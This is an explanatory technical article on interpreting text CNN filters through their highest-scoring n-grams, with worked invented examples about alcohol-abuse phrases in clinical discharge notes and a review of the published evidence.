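# Interpreting text CNN filters by their highest-scoring n-grams, and the problem of misleading phrases in clinical text

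## How a text CNN classifies a document and how its filters are ranked

A convolutional neural network (CNN) for text is a machine-learning model that sorts documents into classes. Given a hospital note, for example, it might estimate the probability that the patient abuses alcohol. The network scores short runs of consecutive words, called n-grams, such as the three-word n-gram (trigram) "history of alcohol". Each score comes from a filter, a set of weights that assigns one number to every n-gram of a fixed length. Training adjusts these weights, along with the network's other parameters, until the network classifies a set of labelled documents reasonably well.

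This makes a trained filter hard to interpret. It may consist of 900 numbers, none of which means much alone. Researchers usually run the network over a collection of documents, sort the n-grams by the score the filter gives them, and read the top of the list. If a filter's ten highest-scoring trigrams all mention drinking, a reader would naturally think of it as an alcohol filter. The method takes little computation and no further training, and a doctor can check the phrases without knowing anything about neural networks.

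It is harder to tell whether the doctor's reading is correct, especially for medical notes, which are full of template text and routine wording. A phrase can score highly because a hospital's note template includes it for a certain kind of patient, or because it describes the usual treatment for a condition rather than the condition itself. Such a phrase still looks sensible on the list, but the network may fail on notes from another hospital. Judging the list requires some knowledge of where the scores come from.

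### From words to a prediction

*Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (Collobert, Weston and colleagues, 2011) set out most of the architecture and used it to label single words, for instance by each word's role in relation to a given verb. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) adapted it to whole sentences. Variants with a single layer of filters beat the best earlier results on four of seven benchmarks, which included film reviews and question types. *Comparing deep learning and concept extraction based methods for patient phenotyping* (Gehrmann, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2018) applied the same design to hospital notes.

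The network first replaces each word with an embedding, a list of $d$ numbers that stands for that word wherever it occurs. In a document of $T$ words, word $t$ becomes

$$x_t = E(\text{word}_t), \qquad x_t \in \mathbb{R}^d$$

where $E$ is a look-up table with one entry for each word in the vocabulary. Kim used 300 numbers per word. They came from word2vec, a method that learns embeddings from unlabelled text (here, 100 billion words of Google News) and gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Similar contexts do not guarantee similar meanings: in these vectors, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good". When Kim let training adjust the vectors as well, on film reviews labelled as positive or negative, the nearest neighbour became "terrible".

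Next come the filters. A filter of width $h$ has $h \times d$ weights and one extra number, the bias $b$. The network lays the filter over words 1 to $h$, then over words 2 to $h+1$, and so on to the end of the document. At each position $i$ it joins the embeddings of the $h$ words end to end, multiplies each number by the matching weight and adds up the products:

$$a_i = w \cdot [x_i;\, x_{i+1};\, \dots;\, x_{i+h-1}] + b$$

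The result $a_i$ is the filter's activation on that n-gram. Kim used 100 filters each of widths 3, 4 and 5. Each trigram filter had 3 × 300 = 900 weights plus a bias. Words at the edge of a text have too few neighbours to fill a window centred on them, so Collobert and colleagues added a dummy "padding" word at both ends. This is why a padding symbol sometimes appears in a list of n-grams.

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces every negative activation with zero:

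$$c_i = \max(0, a_i)$$

Collobert and colleagues had used a function that cuts values off at −1 and 1, but Kim and most later versions of this design use ReLU.

At this point each filter has produced $T-h+1$ numbers, and their count varies with the length of the document. The final layer needs a fixed number of inputs. Max-pooling supplies it by keeping, for each filter, only the highest value in the document:

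$$p = \max(c_1, c_2, \dots, c_{T-h+1})$$

The n-gram that produced this value is the filter's pooled n-gram. Collobert and colleagues chose the maximum over the average because most words in a sentence have no influence on the label. Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2014), in *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences*, pointed out that the maximum cannot distinguish a feature that occurs once from one that occurs many times, and that it loses the order in which features occur. Max pooling also discards far more in a long document than in a short one. The sentences in Kim's benchmarks averaged between 3 and 23 words, while a hospital note can exceed 4,000. For a 4,000-word note, a trigram filter computes 3,998 activations, and pooling keeps only the largest.

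(Some versions swap the last two steps. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, pool first and apply ReLU afterwards. The result is the same, since ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers.)

Finally, a linear output layer turns the pooled values into a score for each class. For class $k$ and filters $j = 1, \dots, m$,

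$$s_k = \beta_k + \sum_{j=1}^{m} W_{kj}\, p_j$$

Here $W_{kj}$ is the output weight of filter $j$ for class $k$, and $\beta_k$ is a constant. A positive output weight means that a high activation raises the score of the class, and a negative one means that it lowers the score. A softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_l}}$$

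For a yes-or-no question, the network needs only one score $s$, which the sigmoid function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts into the probability of "yes". Gehrmann and colleagues used this method and trained a separate network for each medical condition.

Training compares the probabilities with the correct labels and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Kim also used dropout, which sets a random half of the pooled values to zero at each training step so that the filters do not come to depend on one another. Nobody assigns phrases to filters. What a filter responds to is a by-product of reducing the error, so researchers have to find it out after training.

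### An activation is a sum of word scores

The formula for the activation has a convenient property. A filter of width $h$ consists of $h$ slices of $d$ weights, and each slice only ever meets the word in its own position. The sum therefore splits into one term per word:

$$a_i = b + \sum_{s=1}^{h} w_s \cdot x_{i+s-1}$$

Each term $w_s \cdot x_{i+s-1}$ is a slot score, the part of the activation that comes from the word in position $s$. Jacovi and colleagues use these scores to show how much each word in an n-gram adds to its activation. They leave out the bias, which adds the same amount to every n-gram and so doesn't affect which ones score highest on a given filter.

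A word has a separate slot score for each position. A filter may give a word a high score in the middle of a trigram and a score near zero at the start. Words with similar embeddings get similar slot scores in the same position, because the filter multiplies nearly the same numbers by the same weights. This matters in medicine, where the same thing can be written in many ways. For example, clinicians often write "etoh" for alcohol, from EtOH, the chemical shorthand for ethanol. Gehrmann and colleagues trained their embeddings on hospital notes so that synonyms, abbreviations and misspellings would have similar vectors. They report that their network learned to treat "EtOH" and "alcohol" as synonyms without explicit instruction.

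An invented filter of width 3 shows the arithmetic. Write etoh(2) for the slot score of "etoh" as the second word of a trigram. Suppose that the filter has these slot scores, with a bias of zero:

- history(1) = 0.4
- of(1) = 0.1
- denies(1) = −2.5
- etoh(2) = 1.5
- etoh(3) = 1.0
- abuse(3) = 2.0

Every other combination of word and position scores 0. (A real filter would give every word some small number, and "alcohol" would probably score about as high as "etoh".) The sentence "Patient denies any history of etoh abuse" contains five trigrams, and "Patient denies etoh abuse" contains two.

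| Sentence | Trigram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | patient denies any | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | denies any history | −2.5 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |
| First | any history of | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | history of etoh | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| First | of etoh abuse | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Second | patient denies etoh | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second | denies etoh abuse | −2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

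Max-pooling keeps "of etoh abuse" in the first sentence, with a score of 3.6. In the second, the two trigrams tie at 1.0, which becomes the pooled value. Both sentences negate alcohol abuse, but the penalty for "denies" lowers the pooled value only in the second, where the word is in the same trigram as "etoh abuse".

Suppose this is the network's only filter, with an output weight of 1 and an output constant of −2. The first sentence then gets a score of 1.6 and a probability of alcohol abuse of about 0.83. The second gets a score of −1.0 and a probability of about 0.27.

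### How to rank the n-grams

Kalchbrenner and colleagues gave an early example of an n-gram ranking. Their network was more elaborate than Kim's, with two layers of filters and a form of pooling that keeps several values instead of one. In the first layer the filters were seven words wide. For each of 288 feature detectors in that layer, they ranked all the 7-grams in their validation and test sets by activation, and they printed the top five for four of the detectors. For a one-layer network, the procedure for a single filter looks like this:

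1. Choose a corpus and run the trained network over every document in it, without changing any weights.
2. Record each n-gram together with its activation on the filter.
3. Remove duplicates, so that each distinct n-gram appears once.
4. Sort the n-grams from the highest activation to the lowest.
5. Read the top *k*, where *k* is usually a small number such as 5 or 10.

The list can contain only n-grams that occur in the corpus, however strongly other n-grams would activate the filter. The same filter can therefore produce very different lists from cancer reports and from intensive-care notes. In step 2, it is better to record the activation before ReLU, because ReLU turns all negative values into zeros, so their order is lost.

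Removing duplicates does not lose any scores. The activation depends only on the words inside the window, so the same trigram gets the same number from a filter in every document. Without this step, a sentence that a template prints in thousands of notes could fill the whole top ten with copies of itself. But deduplication also hides how common a phrase is, and an n-gram that occurs once in the corpus can sit above one that occurs in every second note. Keeping a count next to each entry solves this. Near-duplicates are more stubborn. The phrase list that Gehrmann and colleagues published for advanced heart disease, from which they had removed duplicates, still has separate entries for "EF 20 30" and for the same phrase with an opening bracket in front. (EF is the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat.)

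A larger choice is whether to rank all n-grams or only the pooled ones. Kalchbrenner and colleagues ranked all of them. For the two invented sentences, this puts "of etoh abuse" (3.6) first, then "history of etoh" (1.4), then the two trigrams that tie at 1.0, and so on down to "denies any history" (−2.5). A ranking of pooled n-grams contains only "of etoh abuse" and whichever of the tied trigrams the software keeps. "History of etoh" is left out, although it scores higher than the tied trigrams, because the only sentence it occurs in also contains "of etoh abuse", which scores higher still.

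The two lists always have the same first entry, since the highest activation in the whole corpus must also be the highest in its own document. Later entries can differ. The full ranking shows what the filter responds to. The pooled ranking includes only n-grams whose activations reached the output layer at least once, so it is closer to what the network has used. It is also much shorter. For 1,610 notes of 4,000 words each, a trigram filter computes about 6.4 million activations but pools at most 1,610 distinct trigrams.

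Some published lists rank phrases by something other than activation. Miotto, Percha and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Acute Low Back Pain Episodes in Primary Care Practice*, trained a CNN to find notes about acute back pain and ranked the pooled n-grams by how much each contributed to the log-odds of the final output, averaged over the notes. Gehrmann and colleagues used a gradient, which measures how much the network's error would change if the filter's value for a phrase changed slightly. In their architecture, only pooled n-grams can have a nonzero gradient. By the formulas above, the size of this gradient depends on the filter's output weight and the predicted probability for the note, not on how high the activation is, so the phrase at the top of such a list need not be the one that activates its filter most.

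### Explaining a filter and explaining a prediction

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two easily confused tasks, explaining what a trained model has learned in general and explaining how it arrived at its output for a single document. An n-gram ranking belongs to the first task because it describes a filter across a whole corpus. A doctor who wants to know why the network flagged a particular patient needs the second kind of explanation, which requires the n-grams that the filters pooled from that patient's note.

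For a network with a single linear output layer, the second kind of explanation can be exact, because the class score is a constant plus one term per filter. Each term is an output weight times a pooled activation from one identifiable n-gram. The score is harder to break down this way when the network has more layers. Miotto and colleagues placed two fully connected layers of 600 units each between the pooling step and the output, so none of their filters has a single output weight.

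Collobert and colleagues had already traced pooled values back to the text. For an example sentence, they counted how many of the network's 300 pooled values came from each word position. Most came from around the verb in question and the word to be labelled.

The invented filter shows how the two kinds of explanation can differ. Its ranking begins with "of etoh abuse", which is a fair description of the filter. But the note "Patient denies etoh abuse" does not contain this trigram. The filter contributed 1.0 there, from a trigram containing "denies", so the top of the ranking would misdescribe the prediction. The ranking also leaves out the output weight. A filter that ranks drinking phrases highly might have a negative weight for the class "alcohol abuse", in which case those phrases would lower the predicted probability.

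### Discharge summaries and the present use of text CNNs

The notes in the study by Gehrmann and colleagues were discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital to record the reasons for the stay, the treatment and the plan for further care. They came from MIMIC-III, a database that Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) released for research and described in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*. It covers 38,597 adults treated in intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012, as well as several thousand newborns. The curators removed names and other identifying details and shifted all the dates. Researchers can get access after completing a course on research with human subjects and signing a data use agreement. Because all the notes come from one hospital, the whole collection reflects its staff's habits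 of wording.

Gehrmann and colleagues selected 1,610 of the 52,746 discharge summaries in MIMIC-III for phenotyping, the task of deciding from a patient's record whether the patient has a given condition. Clinicians and clinical researchers labelled every note at least twice for ten conditions. They marked 196 notes positive for alcohol abuse, which counted only if it was still an active problem when the patient was admitted. A mention of "etoh abuse" is therefore not enough for a positive label, since the drinking may have stopped years before.

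Text CNNs are still used for this kind of work, but they are no longer the leading method. A 2026 review, *The role of artificial intelligence in advancing population-based cancer registration*, describes CNNs that extract the tumour site and other registry entries from pathology reports, largely in pilot studies. Newer designs have overtaken CNNs even among small models built for one task. In *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026) retrained the model that screens reports for Kentucky's cancer registry. It is a hierarchical self-attention network, a type they describe as outperforming CNNs. Phenotyping research has largely moved on to language models, which are trained on large amounts of text before being adapted to a task. For example, *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, by Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), tested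 such models on 380 notes and 29 conditions. Their performance can depend heavily on whether they are also trained on the task itself. *Mortality prediction for ICU patients with mental disorders using large language models* (2025) used discharge summaries to predict deaths. Language models without task training reached accuracies between 0.46 and 0.53 on data where guessing gives 0.5, and fine-tuning improved all the language models significantly.

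## What the arithmetic of a filter does and does not guarantee

Some properties of an n-gram ranking can be derived from the network's equations alone, without experiments, so they hold for both film reviews and hospital notes, regardless of how well the network was trained. The alcohol filters used to illustrate them are invented.

### Two guarantees

An n-gram ranking lists n-grams in the exact order of their activations on a filter. If "of etoh abuse" is above "history of etoh", it has the higher activation in every document. The difference between two n-grams' scores also determines how much the class score changes when one replaces the other as the filter's pooled n-gram. With an output weight of 1, if an edit to a note replaces an n-gram that scores 3.6 with one that scores 1.4, and the other filters' pooled values stay the same, the class score falls by exactly 2.2.

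The other guarantee is that only pooled n-grams reach the output layer of a one-layer network, so the rest do not influence the decision, as Jacovi and colleagues point out. Applied to a 4,000-word note, Kim's 300 filters cover 11,991 windows (3,998 trigrams, 3,997 4-grams and 3,996 5-grams), and at most 300 of them affect the score. Someone could rewrite everything else in the note without changing the predicted probability, provided that no new n-gram scored higher on any filter than the n-gram that filter had pooled.

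Together, these facts mean that a filter with a positive output weight can contribute no more to any document in the ranked corpus than its top activation times that weight. New documents may exceed this limit. For the filter in the earlier example, the top activation in the two sentences was 3.6, but the highest slot scores in the three positions add up to 0.4 + 1.5 + 2.0 = 3.9. The trigram "history etoh abuse" would reach 3.9, and although it appears in neither sentence, it could well appear in a hurried clinical note.

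### Activation and influence

The filter with the larger activation is not always the more important one, because the output layer multiplies each pooled activation by an output weight. A filter with an activation of 3.6 and a weight of 0.05 adds 0.18 to the class score, while a filter with an activation of 0.9 and a weight of 1.2 adds 1.08, six times as much. In a yes-or-no network, the first filter multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 1.2 and the second by about 2.9.

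With a softmax output, even the weight for one class can be misleading, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. Suppose a filter has an output weight of 2.0 for "alcohol abuse" and 1.9 for "no alcohol abuse". An activation of 3.6 then adds 7.2 to the first score and 6.84 to the second, but only the difference of 0.36 affects the prediction.

A filter can also make a large contribution that does nothing to tell patients apart. Imagine a filter that responds to "history of present", from the heading "History of Present Illness", in a hospital where every discharge summary has this heading. If its pooled activation is always 5 and its output weight is 1, it adds 5 to every patient's score. Removing the filter and adding 5 to the output constant would give the same predictions. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, proves the general version of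 this for units with a constant activation, and measures a unit's influence by how much its contribution varies between inputs:

$$\text{influence of filter } j = \text{Var}(p_j) \sum_k W_{kj}^2$$

A filter's influence is the average squared change in the class scores, summed over the classes, when its mean pooled value replaces its actual pooled value. The heading filter has an influence of zero. A filter that pools 0 in half of the notes and 2 in the other half has a variance of 1, so with a single output weight of 1 its influence is 1.

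Deleting a phrase changes the score by the difference between its contribution and that of the next-best n-gram, which takes its place. In "Patient denies any history of etoh abuse", the trigram "of etoh abuse" contributes 3.6. Without the last word, the filter pools "history of etoh" instead, which contributes 1.4. The score falls by 2.2 rather than 3.6, and the predicted probability of alcohol abuse falls from about 0.83 to about 0.35. If the note contained "of etoh abuse" a second time, deleting one copy would not change the score.

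Some experimental evidence also suggests that a high activation is not necessarily important. *Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification* (2019) used a network based on Kim's and replaced each filter's maximum with its second-highest value, third-highest value and so on. Performance varied arbitrarily, and the paper concludes that the size of a value has no apparent correlation with its importance for the task. However, the experiment replaced the values of all filters at once, so this conclusion may not apply to single phrases.

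### Activations on different filters have no common scale

Multiply all the weights of a filter and its bias by 10, and each of its activations becomes ten times as large. ReLU and max-pooling pass this factor on. For any positive number $\alpha$,

$$\max(0, \alpha a) = \alpha \max(0, a), \qquad \max(\alpha c_1, \alpha c_2, \dots) = \alpha \max(c_1, c_2, \dots)$$

Now divide the filter's output weights by the same number. Its term in each class score is back where it started:

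$$\frac{W_{kj}}{\alpha} \cdot \alpha\, p_j = W_{kj}\, p_j$$

The rescaled network makes the same prediction as the original for every possible document. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) gives a short proof of this for fully connected networks, and *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) treats all rescaled versions of a network as one family that represents the same function. Extending the proof to text CNNs requires only the extra step for max-pooling.

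Take the filter with an activation of 0.9 and an output weight of 1.2. After rescaling by 10, it has an activation of 9.0 and a weight of 0.12. It still adds 1.08, and its n-grams are still in the same order, but its activation is now far above the other filter's 3.6. A rule such as "activations above 2 are strong" therefore has no fixed meaning across filters. (The factor has to be positive. A negative one would turn the ranking upside down, and max-pooling would keep different n-grams.)

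Asiaee tested how rescaling affects methods that choose which units of a network to keep, by multiplying units by factors between 0.01 and 100 and adjusting their outgoing weights so that the network still computed the same function. One method kept the units with the highest activation variance. Its selections from the different versions overlapped by 0.35 on average (the number of units in both selections divided by the number in either), while random selections would overlap by about a third. The influence measure that includes output weights chose the same units every time.

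Training does not set these scales completely at random. Kim limited the length of each class's vector of output weights to 3. At that limit, 300 equal weights would each be about 0.17 (3 divided by the square root of 300), although a single filter could have a weight of up to 3. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that rescaling a unit changes the relative speeds at which its incoming and outgoing weights change direction during training. A filter's scale may therefore reflect its starting values and training settings, but it does not measure how important the filter's phrases are.

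### Filters can cancel each other out

Two filters may have the same top-scoring phrases and push the prediction in opposite directions. If both give "of etoh abuse" an activation of 3.6 and their output weights are 1 and −1, their contributions are 3.6 and −3.6, which cancel. Yet each filter's list on its own looks like good evidence that the network uses the phrase.

The pair may still do something useful further down the lists. Let filter A be the alcohol filter from the earlier example, which gives "denies" a slot score of −2.5 at the start of a trigram. Filter B is the same except that this penalty is only −0.5. With output weights of 1 for A and −1 for B, the two sentences about alcohol get these contributions:

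| Sentence | Pooled value, A | Pooled value, B | Joint contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient denies any history of etoh abuse | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Patient denies etoh abuse | 1.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |

Together, the two filters in effect detect a denial. They leave the score unchanged for the mention of alcohol abuse in the first sentence and lower it in the second, where "denies" comes directly before "etoh abuse". A reader would probably call both filters alcohol detectors, because both rankings begin with "of etoh abuse". To notice the effect of "denies", the reader would have to look at lower entries and consider both filters together.

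Dropout probably makes exact cancellation between two filters rare, because in half of the training steps exactly one of the pair is dropped and the other's full contribution goes into the score. Partial cancellation among many filters is still possible.

### Max-pooling always returns an n-gram

A filter for drinking phrases still pools a trigram from a note about a broken wrist. Jacovi and colleagues give a real example from a small network with ten filters, trained on product reviews. One review praised an item as "nice looking and offers good protection". A filter associated with negative reviews had to pool something, and it pooled "looking and offers", whose slot scores add up to just 1.22. This is an accidental n-gram, kept only because nothing else in the review scored higher. (Jacovi and colleagues estimate a threshold for each filter to separate such n-grams from the rest.)

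When a filter's highest activation comes from an irrelevant n-gram and is negative, ReLU sets it to zero. If the activation is positive, the n-gram changes the classifier's score. A positive bias makes a positive activation more likely.

Long documents make high accidental scores more likely too. Suppose that an irrelevant trigram has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring above 2 on some filter, and treat the trigrams as independent. (They are not quite independent in reality, since neighbouring trigrams share words.) A 20-word sentence has 18 trigrams, so the chance that at least one of them scores above 2 is

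$$1 - 0.999^{18} \approx 0.018$$

For the 3,998 trigrams of a 4,000-word note, it is

$$1 - 0.999^{3998} \approx 0.98$$

An activation that would be unusual in a film review can therefore be common in a discharge summary, even one that contains nothing relevant.

Max-pooling also discards counts, so a note gets 3.6 from the filter whether it contains "of etoh abuse" once or ten times. Kalchbrenner and colleagues tried to keep some of this information by taking the *k* highest values in their original order. For classifying sentences, *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) found that a single maximum consistently did better than the highest 5, 10, 15 or 20. The best choice seems to depend on the task. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) describes work by Johnson and Zhang in which one maximum over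 the whole text was best for sentiment, while splitting each document into 20 regions and averaging within them helped with sorting documents by topic. One strong phrase may be enough to show that a reviewer liked a film, but it is less clear whether one is enough to show that a patient has a condition.

### Untrained filters can produce plausible lists

A filter does not need training to treat similar words alike. For two words with embeddings $x$ and $x'$, and any slice of weights $w_s$, the slot scores obey the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

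$$|w_s \cdot x - w_s \cdot x'| \le \|w_s\|\, \|x - x'\|$$

When two words fill the same slot of a filter, their slot scores differ by at most the norm of the filter's slice for that slot times the distance between the words' embeddings. This bound holds for both random and trained weights. If the embeddings of "etoh" and "alcohol" are 0.5 apart and the slice has a norm of 1, their slot scores differ by at most 0.5. So if a random filter happens to give "history of etoh" a high activation, it will give "history of alcohol" a similar one. This similarity comes from the pretrained embeddings, but a reader may conclude that the filter has learned the concept of alcohol.

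Repeated words have a similar effect, even without good embeddings. If a random filter happens to give "etoh" a very high slot score in the middle position, many of its top trigrams will have "etoh" in the middle, so the list will seem to have a theme.

But the inequality only guarantees that words with nearby embeddings get similar scores. Words with similar scores can still have very different embeddings, so the top of a random filter's list may be a jumble, and tests with human readers suggest that it usually would be. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) took the four highest-scoring words on a single dimension of an embedding, added an "intruder" from elsewhere, and asked three crowd workers to find it. The workers' majority answers were right for 26% of word2vec dimensions and 23% of dimensions from GloVe, another set of pretrained embeddings, compared with 20% for guessing.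 *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (Musil and Mareček, 2022) got 31% for word2vec embeddings trained mainly on news text.

A single embedding dimension is equivalent to a filter of width 1 with one nonzero weight, so these results give a rough idea of how often an untrained filter would look meaningful. If readers always find the intruder in a coherent list and otherwise guess, success rates of 23%, 26% and 31% mean that about 4%, 8% and 14% of the lists are coherent. At those rates, between about 11 and 41 of 300 untrained filters would look coherent. Trigrams from real notes might give a higher or lower figure, but this many would be more than enough to fill a page with good examples.

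The same question came up earlier for image networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that the images that most activated a random combination of a trained network's units looked as closely related as those that most activated a single unit. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), however, found that single units matched most concepts better than random combinations did. A coherent list is thus some evidence that training shaped a filter, but comparing it with lists from untrained filters would make the evidence much stronger.

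### What output weights can fix

Printing a filter's output weights beside its ranking solves some of these problems in a one-layer network.

| Problem | Do output weights solve it? | What else a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| High activation, little influence | Mostly | The weights for all classes, and how much the pooled values vary between notes |
| No common scale | Yes, after multiplying weight by activation | Nothing more |
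| Cancellation | Partly | The contributions of all filters to the same notes |
| Accidental n-grams and lost counts | No | The pooled n-grams and the full text of each note |
| Plausible lists from untrained filters | No | Lists from untrained filters on the same corpus |

Output weights do not expose an untrained filter because its output can still help classification, so the network need not give it a weight near zero. The simplest method in *No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) multiplies pretrained word embeddings by random weights, pools the results, and trains only a linear classifier on top. This is much like a text CNN with 4,096 untrained filters of width 1. Its accuracy was 77.4% in labelling film reviews and 88.8% in labelling questions by type. InferSent, a trained sentence encoder, scored 79.7% to 81.1% on the reviews and 88.2% to 90.8% on the questions, depending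 on the version.

The embeddings account for most of the performance on the film reviews, since pooling them without any random weights already gave 77.3%. On the questions, pooling alone gave 81.5% and the random method gave 88.8%, although the random method also gave the classifier far more inputs. A classifier can still make good use of random features. A large output weight shows that the network relies on a filter's values, but the filter may have had much the same list of highest-scoring n-grams before training.

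### Deeper networks weaken the guarantees

Adding a non-linear layer between pooling and the output leaves the ranking of a first-layer filter exact. It is still true that only pooled n-grams get through. What disappears is the fixed link between an activation and the class score. Consider two filters with pooled values $p_1$ and $p_2$, and a network that computes

$$s = p_1 - 2\max(0,\; p_1 + p_2 - 4)$$

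Raising $p_1$ from 2 to 3 raises the score from 2 to 3 if $p_2$ is 0, but lowers it from −2 to −3 if $p_2$ is 4. The first filter's phrases count in favour of the class in one note and against it in another, so no single output weight could describe the filter's effect. Jacovi and colleagues note that each filter's contribution to a class is significantly harder to find with non-linear layers. The back-pain network of Miotto and colleagues is an example of a network with such layers. The scale problem also remains, because the rescaling proof covers ReLU networks of any depth.

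Filters are harder to interpret when they are stacked in layers. A second-layer filter receives the outputs of first-layer filters instead of word embeddings. With widths of 7 and 5 and no pooling in between, it covers 11 words. Its activation no longer splits into one score per word, because the first layer applies a non-linear function.

Kalchbrenner and colleagues used these widths for their two-way sentiment task, but they also pooled between the layers. For a 20-word sentence, each first-layer detector produces 26 values (they padded the sentence at both ends) and passes on the highest 10. The 7-grams behind these 10 values can easily cover the whole sentence, so the fact that only pooled n-grams get through rules out very little. The second layer then combines values that pooling has made adjacent, even if their words were far apart. As Kalchbrenner and colleagues explain, a detector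 in a higher layer can therefore respond to several separate n-grams at once. The same phrase may get different activations in different documents, depending on what else survived the pooling. A list of continuous phrases therefore cannot fully describe the detector.

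## What rankings from trained networks show

The equations do not show what filters learn in practice. Since 2014, researchers have been reading ranked lists of n-grams from trained text CNNs. They have mostly used networks that classify reviews, because anyone can judge whether a phrase from a review is praise or complaint.

### The first lists

Kalchbrenner and colleagues trained their sentiment network on 6,920 film-review sentences and the labelled phrases within them. It correctly classified 86.8% of the test sentences as positive or negative. They named four of its 288 first-layer detectors and published a list for each. The "positive" list begins with "lovely comedic moments and several fine performances", and the "negative" list includes "it fails the most basic test as". The other two detectors respond to small words that modify the sentiment around them. In the "not" list, "n't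 have any huge laughs in its" is a complaint and "n't stop me from enjoying much of" is praise. Every entry in the "too" list contains "too", and in three of the five it is both the second and the fifth word.

The 7-gram ", too dull and pretentious to be" appears in both the "negative" and the "too" lists. It fits both names equally well, so a reader needs the other entries to choose between them. The paper also mentions detectors for "all", "or" and "as ... as", but doesn't report how many of the remaining 284 were this easy to name.

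These detectors are also simpler than the filters in Kim's design. Each one uses only one of the 48 numbers in a word's embedding, and there are 288 because each of the six filters has a separate row of weights for each number. A detector has seven weights, one per position. It ranks the vocabulary in the same order at every position with a positive weight, and in the reverse order at every position with a negative weight. A filter that uses the whole embedding can rank the vocabulary differently at each position, so it can respond to more complicated patterns, which may be harder to name.

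Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*, used filters that read the whole embedding, but they visualised documents instead of filters. For each film review, they treated the opposite of the network's prediction as the correct label and measured how strongly the resulting error depended on each word or sentence. They then gave only the highest-ranked sentences to a separate, much simpler classifier. With a fifth of the sentences, its accuracy was 82.67%, compared with 83.03% on full reviews and 73.20% on the same share of randomly chosen sentences. Using the first and last sentences of each review gave only 68.62%, partly because many reviews open with a plot summary.

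This is stronger evidence than a few good examples because it covers a whole test set and includes a random baseline. It shows that the selected sentences express the reviewers' opinions. But the accuracy is that of the second classifier, so it provides little evidence about how the CNN itself reached its predictions, and none about any single filter.

Inspecting a network can also reveal features that improve other models. *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension*, a 2016 paper, examined the requests to Wikipedia editors that most activated each unit of a CNN. Some units matched strategies that linguists had already described, such as opening with praise ("nice work so far on your rewrite"). A linear classifier based on known linguistic features had an accuracy of 82.6%. Adding features discovered by inspecting the network raised this to 83.8%, compared with 85.8%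 for the CNN.

*Character-Aware Neural Language Models* (Kim, Jernite and colleagues, 2015) describes a network with filters that slide over the letters of a word. The researchers expected each filter to pick out morphemes, the meaningful parts of words, such as "un-" and "-ful", but the letter sequences that maximised the filters generally did not correspond to valid morphemes. The network still predicted the next word in English text about as well as the best existing models, with around 60% fewer parameters, so filters can evidently be useful even when their highest-scoring sequences do not match familiar linguistic units.

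### The best n-gram in the text is not the best possible one

Jacovi and colleagues studied networks with a single layer of filters, where every activation is a sum of slot scores. One network classified Amazon electronics reviews from a data set called Elec, which has 200,000 training reviews. For each filter, they compared the highest-scoring n-gram in the text with the highest-scoring n-gram possible with the vocabulary. The second is easy to find by taking the highest-scoring word for each position separately.

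| Best trigram in the reviews | Activation | Best word for each position | Activation | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| poorly designed junk | 7.31 | poorly / displaying / landfill | 10.28 | 29% |
| still working perfect | 6.42 | saves / delight / invaluable | 9.00 | 29% |
| one little hitch | 5.72 | path / delight / everyday | 9.54 | 40% |
| a mediocre product | 6.91 | began / mediocre / product | 8.42 | 18% |

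Averaged over all filters, the best real n-gram scored 2.5 (30%) lower than the best possible one. Real n-grams almost never scored high in every slot.

The artificial combinations are much harder to interpret than the real ones, partly because of how the network learns. Max-pooling discards every n-gram except the highest-scoring one, so training does little to correct the slot score of a word that rarely occurs in a winning n-gram. In the filter that ranks "still working perfect" first, the word "crt" (an old type of screen) scores 2.10 in the first position, more than "works" at 1.91 or "still" at 1.58, but none of the filter's top seven n-grams contains it. Jacovi and colleagues consider such a score essentially random. Listing the best words for each position would therefore be a poor substitute for ranking n-grams.

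A filter also scores word combinations that never appeared in its training data. Johnson and Zhang (2014), in *Effective Use of Word Order for Text Categorization with Convolutional Neural Networks*, saw this as a strength. If a filter has learned to give "I love" a high score, it will probably give "we love" a high score too, even if the training texts never include it. Nonsense can get a high score in the same way. With the slot scores above, "crt holding perfect" would get 2.10 + 1.81 + 3.62 = 7.53, more than any trigram in the reviews. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that someone could insert such n-grams into a text to make the network misclassify it, though they did not test this.

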